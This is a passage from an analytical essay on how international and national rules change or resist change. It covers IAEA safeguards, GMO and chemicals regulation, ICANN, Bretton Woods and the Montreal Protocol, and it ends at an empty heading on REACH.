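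- Conversion turns an existing rule to a new purpose. The US Congress created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment in 1964, but officials and civil rights groups persuaded courts to read the law broadly, and it became the basis of a strong affirmative action regime.

Such changes can add up. Britain's Labour Party set out to abolish the House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but never did. Instead, governments cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most hereditary members around 2000. By 2006 its members had become prominent defenders of civil liberties.

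Mahoney and Thelen predict the mode of change from two variables. One is how easily defenders of the existing rule can block a change. The other is how much room the rule leaves for interpretation or uneven enforcement. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, applied the scheme to Germany:

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
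| **Strong vetoes** | Layering: means-tested benefits added beside social insurance | Drift: collective wage agreements that cover fewer and fewer workers |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement: relatively rare | Conversion: employers' attempt to reinterpret the law on local wage deals |

Strong vetoes make displacement difficult because it requires a direct attack on the old rule. They also hinder conversion, since defenders can often block a new way of applying the rule. They are less effective against layering, which leaves the old rule in place. Drift is even harder to veto because nobody has to propose anything. To stop it, defenders must get the rule updated, and their opponents can veto the update.

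The venue mattered in the German example of conversion. Employers went to court because unions and their allies could have blocked a new law in parliament. German law lets a company and its works council depart from a union wage agreement only if the change benefits the worker, and the employers argued that lower pay in return for job security was a benefit. The unions had won these cases by the time Thelen wrote, so the attempt at conversion had not succeeded.

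Attempts to change international treaties usually face strong vetoes, so the theory predicts that treaties will change through layering or drift. That fits premise 2, but Thelen's remark that displacement is rare even in national politics fits it less well. If governments seldom replace major institutions at home either, the difference between national and international rules may be smaller than the premise suggests. But she was writing about rich countries' labour and welfare institutions, which have unusually powerful defenders, so her remark may not apply to ordinary legislation.

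### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The history of nuclear safeguards is a good test of the prediction because the underlying treaty has never changed. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Some proposals for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Amending the treaty requires approval from a majority of its parties, including all its nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The board has 35 members today. If 35 states could each veto an amendment, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing to it, all of them would agree about 17% of the time.

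In the early 1970s the IAEA's members settled on a standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In practice, though, inspectors mainly checked material that the state had declared, at agreed points in declared facilities.

Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They found a large hidden programme to enrich uranium, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha.

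The agreements had always covered all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors looked only at what the state declared, and Iraq exploited the difference. This was not drift, in which technology outgrows the rules, because Iraq's main method of enrichment dated from the American bomb project of the 1940s.

The IAEA's first response was close to conversion. In 1992 its board affirmed that the existing agreements allowed special inspections at undeclared places. It also asked states to hand over the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

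North Korea soon showed how little this achieved against a state that refused to cooperate. In 1993 it rejected the IAEA's request for a special inspection of two sites. It left the agency the following year and argued that its safeguards agreement no longer fully bound it, though the IAEA maintained that the agreement remained in force.

The agency's staff meanwhile separated further reforms that they could introduce under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples in places that inspectors already visited, from those that needed new legal authority. For the second group, the board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. This was a clear case of layering, because each state that accepts the protocol adds it to its existing safeguards agreement.

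The protocol is meant to let inspectors detect undeclared activities as well as check declared ones (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). States must report on uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

This was a large change in what inspectors could do, and it required no amendment to the NPT. It did not alter the treaty's distinction between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Enforcement also stayed much the same. The IAEA can still report a violation to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

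The model text came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, but its adoption has taken far longer. In a 2021 resolution quoted by the Japanese peace initiative Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's members called joining the protocol "the sovereign decision of any State". According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), Australia's protocol came into force in December 1997 and Austria's in 2004. The board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024.

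By then, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined the 137 in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board (EEAS, 2026). That brought the total to 140, nearly three decades after the board approved the model protocol.

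The percentage of states with an Additional Protocol is a poor measure of the remaining risk, because many of them have hardly any nuclear material and some states without one have substantial programmes. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) lists Argentina, which operates nuclear power plants, as having a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol.

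Saudi Arabia may build up a nuclear industry without the protocol. Its proposed agreement with the United States on civil nuclear cooperation does not include the protocol, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (Murphy, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the deal would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such inspections would not have exposed the parts of Iraq's programme that lay outside its declared sites.

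Even a comprehensive safeguards agreement works only while the state lets inspectors in. Iran's has been in force since 1974. Israel and the United States attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 (IAEA, 2026), and in November 2026 the IAEA was still urging Iran to give inspectors access to key sites (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026).

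Uncontroversial reforms can be slow too. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed inspection rules. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. But each state had to accept the change, and 15 states still had the old text almost twenty years later, according to the IAEA's report on 2024.

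The record mostly supports Mahoney and Thelen. Vetoes over the treaty were strong, and the largest change came through layering. But the board's decisions in 1992 look like conversion, which their scheme associates with weak vetoes. A plausible explanation is that no single state has a formal veto on the board, even though its members usually seek consensus. German employers similarly chose the courts over parliament. If so, the theory gives a firm prediction only if we know beforehand which forum will decide.

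The reform of safeguards strengthened arms control by giving inspectors new powers in most of the world's states. But it fell well short of a reset, because it left the old agreements in place and took decades to spread.

### How institutions resist gradual change

Determined reformers cannot always find a way around an old rule, even though they did in these cases. Capoccia argues in *When do institutions “bite”?* that theories of gradual change make rules look too malleable, because they explain in detail how people reshape institutions but give much less detail on how institutions stop them. It then becomes unclear why anyone should study the rules instead of the groups that fight over them.

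He emphasises two sources of resistance. One is control over timing. People who decide when a reform is discussed can delay it until public interest fades and the coalition behind it breaks up. The slow spread of the Additional Protocol gives this some support, although each government controls only its own timetable for adopting the protocol, so Algeria could wait twenty years without stopping Australia from adopting it.

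The other is the repeated use of the same categories across many connected rules. Officials and judges then have reason to keep applying them, because departing from them in one area looks inconsistent with all the others and may damage their reputation. Reformers have to challenge the categories themselves, which takes time and public argument. Capoccia's example is the West German distinction between legitimate and illegitimate political activity, which ran through the rules on parties, associations, free expression and public employment. The distinction survived fierce protests in the 1970s over the political vetting of civil servants.

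Capoccia accepts that such categories can be overturned, and cites women's suffrage as a case in which people eventually overturned one. He also doubts that scholars can always agree on whether a gradual change has transformed an institution, since that depends on what they consider its core. The 1997 protocol transformed nuclear safeguards if their core was the checking of declared material, but changed very little if it was the unequal bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without.

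That bargain also fits his argument about categories. Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and the safeguards system follows the same division. India first tested a device in 1974 and now has a nuclear arsenal, but it is still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology allowed civil nuclear trade with India by exempting it from their guidelines, without changing the definition.

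## Technology rules that outlasted the reasons for them

A rule may last a long time because it is locked in, or because the people who could change it still support it. It is hard to tell which until those people change their minds. If they drop the rule soon afterwards, their support probably kept it in place, but if it stays for decades, something else is keeping it there.

It also matters whether the rule created its own defenders, as Hanrieder argued happened with the WHO's regional offices, or whether its defenders held the same views before it existed.

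The rules for genetically modified crops, industrial chemicals and internet addresses support scepticism about a global reset. In all three cases, some of the original reasons for the rules weakened or disappeared, but much of the original approach survived repeated attempts to change it.

### Genetically modified crops

In 1986 the US government decided that genetic engineering needed no new law. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests already covered most of the products, and agencies could apply them sooner than Congress could pass a new statute. The products were also too varied for one law to cover easily. The policy was meant to be flexible enough "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". That June, the Los Angeles Times quoted David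 Kingsbury, who headed the White House group behind the policy, as saying that "a given product is regulated as a product, not by the technique".

The European Community chose to regulate the technique of genetic modification. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) required a risk assessment and official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism (GMO). It defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The Council of the European Communities reasoned that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. It also feared that different national rules would obstruct trade within the common market.

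The directive exempted older techniques with a long safety record, including the radiation and chemicals that breeders had used for decades to cause random mutations. A crop that tolerated a weedkiller was therefore exempt if the tolerance came from a random mutation, but not if it came from an inserted gene.

Different industries grew up under the American and European rules. More than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant is now genetically engineered. European farmers grow hardly any such crops, and many organic and "GMO-free" businesses there rely on the labelling and tracing rules to keep their supplies separate.

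The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European system at the WTO in 2003, after the EU had stopped approving new products. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the EU's delays and several national bans, but it did not require the EU to give up its approval system. By then the EU had replaced the 1990 directive with a stricter one that kept the same basic definition. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer concluded in 2009 that, after the initial choices, both the American and European systems had become "highly resistant to change" (quoted in Bühl, Malarciuc and Völlmecke, *Transatlantic Differences in GMO Regulation*).

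Newer gene-editing tools can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving any foreign gene behind, and the result may be indistinguishable from a natural mutation. French farming and environmental groups argued in court that such plants were GMOs. The EU's highest court largely agreed (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). It reasoned that the new techniques could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene and could produce new varieties far faster than older mutation techniques, so exempting them would defeat the law's purpose and violate the precautionary principle. The court left the older techniques exempt.

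The ruling applied a 1990 definition to techniques developed later. It also started the process that changed the law. In 2019 the member states' governments asked for a study. The European Commission published it in 2021 and made a proposal in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the resulting regulation on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until it begins to apply on 17 July 2028.

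The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Category 1 contains plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. GMO law no longer applies to these plants once officials verify that they meet this description. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under GMO law, with some adaptations such as a tailored risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1 (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reprints Parliament's explanation).

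This is a substantial change, but much of the 1990 choice remains. Plants with genes from unrelated species still need full approval. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that the EU still has no similar pathway for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Organic farmers are not allowed to use the new plants. The EU also did not simply adopt the American approach. Hungary objected that the new categories depend on the type, size and number of genetic changes and ignore the plant's new traits and their possible risks.

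The vote was close. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) for 21 April show that six states voted against the text and three, including Germany, abstained. EU law requires support from at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 18 states in favour represented about 66%, so the reform would have failed at that point if Sweden had also abstained.

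Opponents then went to court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports one case brought by Slovakia and another by a German organic breeding association and others. The campaign group SAFE (2026), which supports Slovakia, says the Slovak suit relies on the 2018 ruling. That seems a weak basis, because the Court was interpreting a directive and EU legislators can change directives. Slovakia may do better with the precautionary principle, which is in the EU treaties and so binds legislators too.

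The rival explanation for why the European rules lasted is that Europeans disliked genetically modified food. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, attributes much of the transatlantic difference to changes in the politics of risk regulation in Europe. The timing supports this. The fiercest opposition came in the late 1990s, after the British government acknowledged in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The directive was already several years old and had nothing to do with that scandal.

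But the rules also created some of their own defenders. The Austrian association ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents producers of food labelled as GMO-free, welcomed the Slovak lawsuit in September 2026 and complained that the new regulation creates large obstacles for them. Its members' business depends on knowing which ingredients are genetically modified. The coalition behind the German case also includes plant breeders, food processors and traders. These groups did not stop the reform, and other parts of the industry wanted it. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European agri-food organisations welcomed its adoption.

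England gives a rough idea of how much of the delay came from the EU's procedures. It inherited the same definition when Britain left the EU's legal order at the end of 2020. In March 2023 Parliament passed a law exempting many gene-edited plants from GMO rules, and the detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025. England's change took less than five years from Britain's exit, while the EU's will take ten from the court ruling to the day its new rules apply. English ministers had a parliamentary majority and did not need the consent of 15 governments. But they may also have faced weaker opposition from organic farmers and the public, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vetoes.

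The American system has also lasted, although the country's biotechnology industry is no longer in its infancy. Its main weakness is that some new products fall into gaps between the old laws. The US Department of Agriculture had overseen modified plants because they might be plant pests, often because developers had used genetic material from a bacterium that infects plants. In 2016 the department decided that it had no authority over a mushroom edited to resist browning, because the mushroom contained no such material. The choice of technique could therefore determine whether the department reviewed a plant, even though the policy was to ignore the technique.

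The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* acknowledged that the system's complexity confused the public and burdened smaller companies, but the January 2017 update mainly clarified which agency did what. The Department of Agriculture rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the revision in December 2024, which brought the older rules back.

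Still, there is little sign that powerful Americans wanted a new general statute and failed to get it. Large seed companies did well under the old laws, and administrations of both parties kept them. Congress did act when the politics of labelling changed. In 2016 it passed a law requiring food companies to disclose bioengineered ingredients, partly to replace a stricter Vermont law. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, argue that the American and European systems have grown closer over time, with each adopting similar elements.

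Pollack and Shaffer were right that both systems resisted change, but neither was locked in. The evidence for lock-in would be stronger if there had been a period when European voters, farmers and most governments all wanted to abandon the 1990 approach and could not. The years from 2018 to 2026 come closest, but a large minority of governments still defended the approach then.

### Industrial chemicals in the United States

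The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the agency for review at least 90 days in advance. About 62,000 substances already in commerce could stay on the market without this review.

Congress granted this exemption because nobody could have tested tens of thousands of chemicals at once. It also wanted the EPA to avoid "unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation", in the words of the Act. But the exemption had no end date. The EPA could order tests of an old chemical only after showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people or the environment were exposed to large amounts of it. For many chemicals, the agency could not show either without the data that the tests would have provided. Over the next three decades,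 it required testing of only about 200 of the 62,000.

Manufacturers came to depend on the old substances because they had built plants and products around them. The Act gave them another reason to keep using those substances, since an untested old chemical faced less scrutiny than a new one that might have been safer.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard it was to remove a substance once it was on the market. In July 1989, after ten years of assembling its case, the agency banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the judges found that the EPA had not properly considered alternatives short of a ban.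 They also thought that parts of the ban cost too much for the lives it would save, noting that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the asbestos in the pipes, shingles and roof coatings the EPA wanted to ban.

The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. The EPA did not complete another restriction of an existing chemical under the same provision until 2019.

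Asbestos stayed legal in the United States for decades partly because of a single phrase in the 1976 Act, but also because falling use removed much of the urgency from changing it. The EU agreed in 1999 to ban the remaining uses of asbestos by 2005, so a rich economy could do without nearly all of it. American companies also largely gave it up, even without a general ban. US consumption fell from a peak of about 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to below 1,000 tonnes a year by the late 2010s, largely because of lawsuits by injured workers and earlier health rules.

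Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey introduced bills to reform the Act from 2005 onwards, but they stalled for years. The chemical industry's position then began to shift. States were passing their own restrictions, the EU had adopted a stricter chemicals law called REACH, and retailers were under pressure to drop certain substances. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association, published principles for modernising the Act. After seven years of bargaining, the House of Representatives passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016.

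The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering the cost of restricting it. It also let the agency order tests directly and set deadlines for evaluating existing chemicals. Companies had been the strongest opponents of reform, and reformers won their consent by offering limits on the states' power to adopt their own restrictions.

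The EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. Most of it went into equipment for making chlorine, and the agency gave some plants up to 12 years to convert. In June 2025 the EPA told a court that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan a few weeks later. By the end of 2024 the agency had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it chose to evaluate under the new law.

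Grandfathering has proved harder to undo than the rest. When the EPA updated its list in 2019, it found that companies were still using 40,655 of the 86,228 substances on it. The reform requires the agency to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way at a time, and each should take about three years. At that minimum pace, fully evaluating every chemical in use would take about 6,000 years. Most probably do not need a full evaluation, but a new law changes little for old products if regulators have to review them one by one.

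The rival explanation works better here than for the European crop rules. Chemical companies had lobbied against strict controls before 1976, so the Act did not create their opposition. They preferred the old law for three decades, and Congress changed it within seven years after they publicly changed their position. Lock-in would explain the Act's survival only if the companies had wanted reform much earlier and failed to get it. Two developments do fit path dependence. The agency's defeat in 1991 discouraged it from trying again for 25 years, and the backlog of unreviewed chemicals became too large for any Congress to clear quickly.

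### Internet names and numbers

When someone types a web address, computers look up the matching number in a directory called the Domain Name System. The top level of that directory is the root zone, a file listing endings such as .com and .fr and where to find more information about each. Everyone needs the same file, because if two rival versions were in use, one address could lead to different places depending on who typed it.

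No treaty settled who should keep this file. In the early years a computer scientist in California, Jon Postel, and his colleagues did much of the work under research contracts with the US government. Engineers set technical standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which first met in 1986 and decides by "rough consensus" without formal votes. By the late 1990s the internet had become too commercial for such an informal arrangement. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce recognised a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), as the body to manage names and numbers. The department thought private management would be more flexible than an intergovernmental organisation.

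American oversight of ICANN was supposed to be temporary. The US Commerce Department hoped to withdraw by September 2000, but it kept its contract with ICANN and its power to approve changes to the root zone until 2016. Other governments resented one state having this power. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, several wanted an intergovernmental body to take charge of internet policy. They accepted a compromise that left ICANN unchanged and created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society can discuss policy but cannot make binding decisions.

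A second attempt came in December 2012, when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and telegraph services. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers, but withdrew it after strong opposition. The final treaty did not transfer authority over names and numbers, but it contained articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and the conference also adopted a non-binding resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies considered even this an opening for government control.

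Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new treaty, 89 did, including Russia, China, Brazil and most African and Arab states. The United States, Japan and nearly all European countries refused. The treaty took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted it, while the 1988 text continued to apply to the others. Updating the rules gave the majority no control over the root zone.

Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013 made the US government's oversight of ICANN harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. ICANN and its users spent two years designing new ways to hold the organisation to account. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and American oversight ended when the contract expired on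 1 October 2016.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly reviewed the internet governance arrangements agreed in Tunis. It endorsed the participation of governments, companies, engineers and civil society in running the internet and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. It did not give a UN body control of domain names and IP addresses, which ICANN still coordinates in 2026.

The internet has the strongest increasing returns of the three cases, because a shared directory becomes more useful with every network that joins. Even governments that dislike ICANN still use the common root. China blocks many foreign websites but has not cut its users off from the global system of names. A 2019 Russian law provides for a national version that could work if the country were disconnected, but Russian networks normally use the global one. Both governments can control what people see at home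 without giving up the benefits of a shared system.

However, these returns protect the single root more than they protect ICANN. A UN agency could publish the same root zone file, and users would notice no difference. ICANN may instead have survived because the United States, its allies and the large internet companies prefer it to a body run by governments. The 2016 handover fits this explanation, since the US government gave up its own role only on terms that kept other governments from taking over.

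The nearest thing to an experiment came in January 1998, when Postel asked the organisations that ran the internet's root servers, the computers that distribute the root zone, to take the file from his own machine instead of the US government's contractor. Eight of the twelve agreed, and the internet kept working. He reversed the change within days when a White House adviser objected. Moving the root was evidently technically easy, at least in 1998, and the obstacle was the US government. A transfer today would affect far more people and a much larger industry. To show that ICANN itself is locked in, one would need to see its main supporters agree on a replacement and then fail to make the switch, but they have never tried to replace it.

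## Attempts to replace a whole set of rules

Governments have occasionally replaced a whole set of rules at once, or come close. The strongest cases against lock-in are the Bretton Woods agreements of 1944 on money and finance, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and REACH, the EU's chemicals law of 2006. The exchange-rate rules agreed at Bretton Woods collapsed between 1971 and 1973, so even well-established rules can disappear quickly. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed even though it had almost no existing rules to replace.

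None of these cases passes all four tests for a global reset:

| | Covers most major states | Replaces most existing rules | Takes only a few years | Exempts no incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bretton Woods, 1944** | Mostly, but the Soviet Union stayed out | Partly, since most old rules had already lapsed | In force in 1945, working fully from the end of 1958 | No, members could keep wartime currency controls for a time |
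| **End of fixed exchange rates, 1971–78** | Mostly, but not the Soviet Union | Only the exchange-rate rules | Two years in practice, seven in law | Does not apply, since each country could choose its own system |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Yes | No, there were few to replace | Yes in rich countries, longer elsewhere | Partly, with allowances for some new factories |
| **REACH, 2006** | No, only the EU and a few neighbours | Yes, for most industrial chemicals | Three years to adopt, eleven more to phase in | Mostly, after the phase-in |
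| **Baruch Plan, 1946 (as proposed)** | Yes | No, there were few to replace | No fixed timetable | No, the United States would have kept its bombs at first |

### Bretton Woods

Before the Second World War, no treaty governed exchange rates. Countries on the gold standard promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed amount of gold, but countries could join or leave at will, and those in difficulty could not count on help from the others. *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System* (Truman, 2017) describes how this arrangement broke down in the Great Depression.

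In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met for three weeks in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. IMF members had to fix the value of their currencies in gold or dollars, and the United States sold gold to foreign governments at 35 dollars an ounce. A member could adjust its rate by up to 10% more or less freely but needed the IMF's approval for larger changes. In return, it could borrow from the IMF when it ran short of foreign currency. Members could also stop investors from moving money across their borders, although an international conference in Brussels had condemned all such barriers in 1920.

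Writing in *The Contemporary Reform of Global Financial Governance* in 2009, the political scientist Eric Helleiner counted the treatment of capital flows among the Bretton Woods conference's "genuine innovations". But his chapter "Incremental Origins of Bretton Woods", in *International Politics and Institutions in Time* (edited by Orfeo Fioretos), argues that the agreements grew out of a series of earlier steps.

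*International Policy Coordination for Development* (Helleiner, 2015) traces parts of the IMF and the World Bank to earlier US plans for Latin America. In 1936 the United States began making short-term loans to Latin American governments on the initiative of Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury official who later drafted the American plan for both institutions. White's colleagues remarked that his first draft of the IMF simply made that policy multilateral. He based the World Bank's development lending on a plan for an Inter-American Bank, which he had helped draft in 1939 and 1940 and which Congress never approved.

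One reason to doubt that Bretton Woods was a reset is that there was little left to replace. The gold standard had collapsed about ten years earlier, and few governments wanted it back. Agreeing on new rules after the old ones have failed is easier than removing rules that still work and have defenders. The negotiators clearly built on earlier ideas too, but that is a weak reason for doubt, because new rules can contain old ideas and still replace the old rules.

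One old institution, the Bank for International Settlements, did have defenders, and it still exists. The conference recommended closing the bank, an organization of central banks founded in 1930, as soon as possible. According to Truman, governments dropped the idea because it would have required another treaty and because European central banks lobbied to keep it.

The new system also took a long time to work. The agreements came into force in December 1945, but members could keep their wartime restrictions on buying foreign currency for a transitional period. Under American pressure, Britain lifted many of its restrictions in July 1947, but it reimposed them five weeks later after losing a large part of its dollar reserves. The main Western European currencies did not become freely convertible for trade until the end of 1958. In a 2010 article quoted in the blog post *Is the Subprime Crisis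 a Transformative Event?*, Helleiner concluded that the new financial system came from a long historical process, not a single meeting.

In the same article he attributed the conference's success partly to concentrated power. The United States held most of the world's monetary gold and was the only large lender, so it could set many of the terms. No country had that much leverage after the 2008 financial crisis, when reforms were "more incremental than transformative", as Helleiner put it in *Restoring the Development Dimension of Bretton Woods*.

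### The end of fixed exchange rates

The exchange-rate rules depended on the American promise to sell gold. By the late 1960s foreign governments held more dollars than the United States could redeem for gold, and investors were moving ever larger sums from one currency to another. To keep the mark from rising, West Germany's central bank bought a billion dollars on 4 May 1971 and another billion in the first hour of trading the next day, then stopped. On 15 August President Richard Nixon suspended the sale of gold to foreign governments.

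Nixon called the measure temporary, and finance ministers intended to repair the system. They agreed on new fixed rates in December 1971, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating, so markets largely set their value.

A committee representing the IMF's whole membership tried to design a replacement between 1972 and 1974. The United States wanted countries with large surpluses to do more to reduce them. France wanted the United States to settle its deficits in gold or another reserve asset instead of in more dollars. Neither gave way. The committee eventually published an outline of a reformed system, but governments never built it.

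Truman, who assisted the chairman of one of the committee's technical groups, argues that the negotiations were deadlocked before the oil crisis of October 1973, which is commonly blamed for ending them. He thinks governments had got used to the flexibility of floating exchange rates and did not want to give it up. In 1976 they agreed to amend the IMF's founding treaty to make floating legal. By 1978 three-fifths of the members, with four-fifths of the votes, had accepted the amendment, which was enough to make it binding on all of them.

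The IMF outlasted the rules it was set up to run. It stopped policing fixed exchange rates but began to monitor its members' exchange-rate policies more generally. It also began offering longer loans in 1974 and became a leading lender in the debt crises of the 1980s. This resembles conversion, in which an existing institution gets a new purpose, except that governments also changed the legal text.

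The collapse is good evidence against lock-in. Central banks had organised their work around fixed rates for a quarter of a century and spent billions defending them, yet the rates were gone within two years. But the United States could end the old rules alone by breaking one promise, whereas a new set needed broad agreement. Each country then chose its own exchange-rate policy. Opponents of an international rule may therefore be able to end it easily but unable to replace it.

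### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean electronic circuits when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 the parties had decided that rich countries should stop using them by 1996, except for a few essential purposes. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

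Countries gave up CFCs much sooner than one might expect from path dependence, given the large industry that had grown up around them. Trade is part of the reason. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also had to stop exporting to them, so each new party made it more costly to stay out. Increasing returns, which usually protect old rules, therefore helped a new one to spread. For example, suppose joining costs a country 5, and staying out costs it 1 in lost trade for every member. It is better off outside when there are four members and better off inside when there are six.

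Money also helped. China and India objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments still argue about the amounts. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the fund would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties approved 695 million dollars, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

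The biggest advantage was probably that substitutes were available or within reach. Many aerosol makers had already switched to cheap hydrocarbons because the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Substitutes for refrigerants cost more, but the largest CFC producer, the American company DuPont, was well placed to make and sell them. Unusually, the companies with the most to lose from the new rules could also profit from them by selling substitutes.

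Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* also gives the parties a quick way to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they try to reach consensus and fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice. For example, the parties agreed on several changes in Vienna in December 1995. The official notice, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), is dated 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August.

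This procedure largely removes the veto problem. If each of 198 parties independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a change, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 26,000, while a two-thirds majority would be almost certain. In practice the parties have adopted these changes by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

Adding a new group of chemicals takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). The amendment still seems to be working. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali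 Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The Montreal Protocol was strict and became universal, but it displaced very little law, so it was not a reset. A few governments had already restricted CFCs, and the treaty let them keep those measures or go further. It also accommodated incumbents. A country could add to its permitted level the output of CFC factories that were already under construction or contract when governments signed the treaty, if its legislation had provided for them before 1987. The Soviet Union wanted this clause because its five-year plan included such factories.

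### REACH

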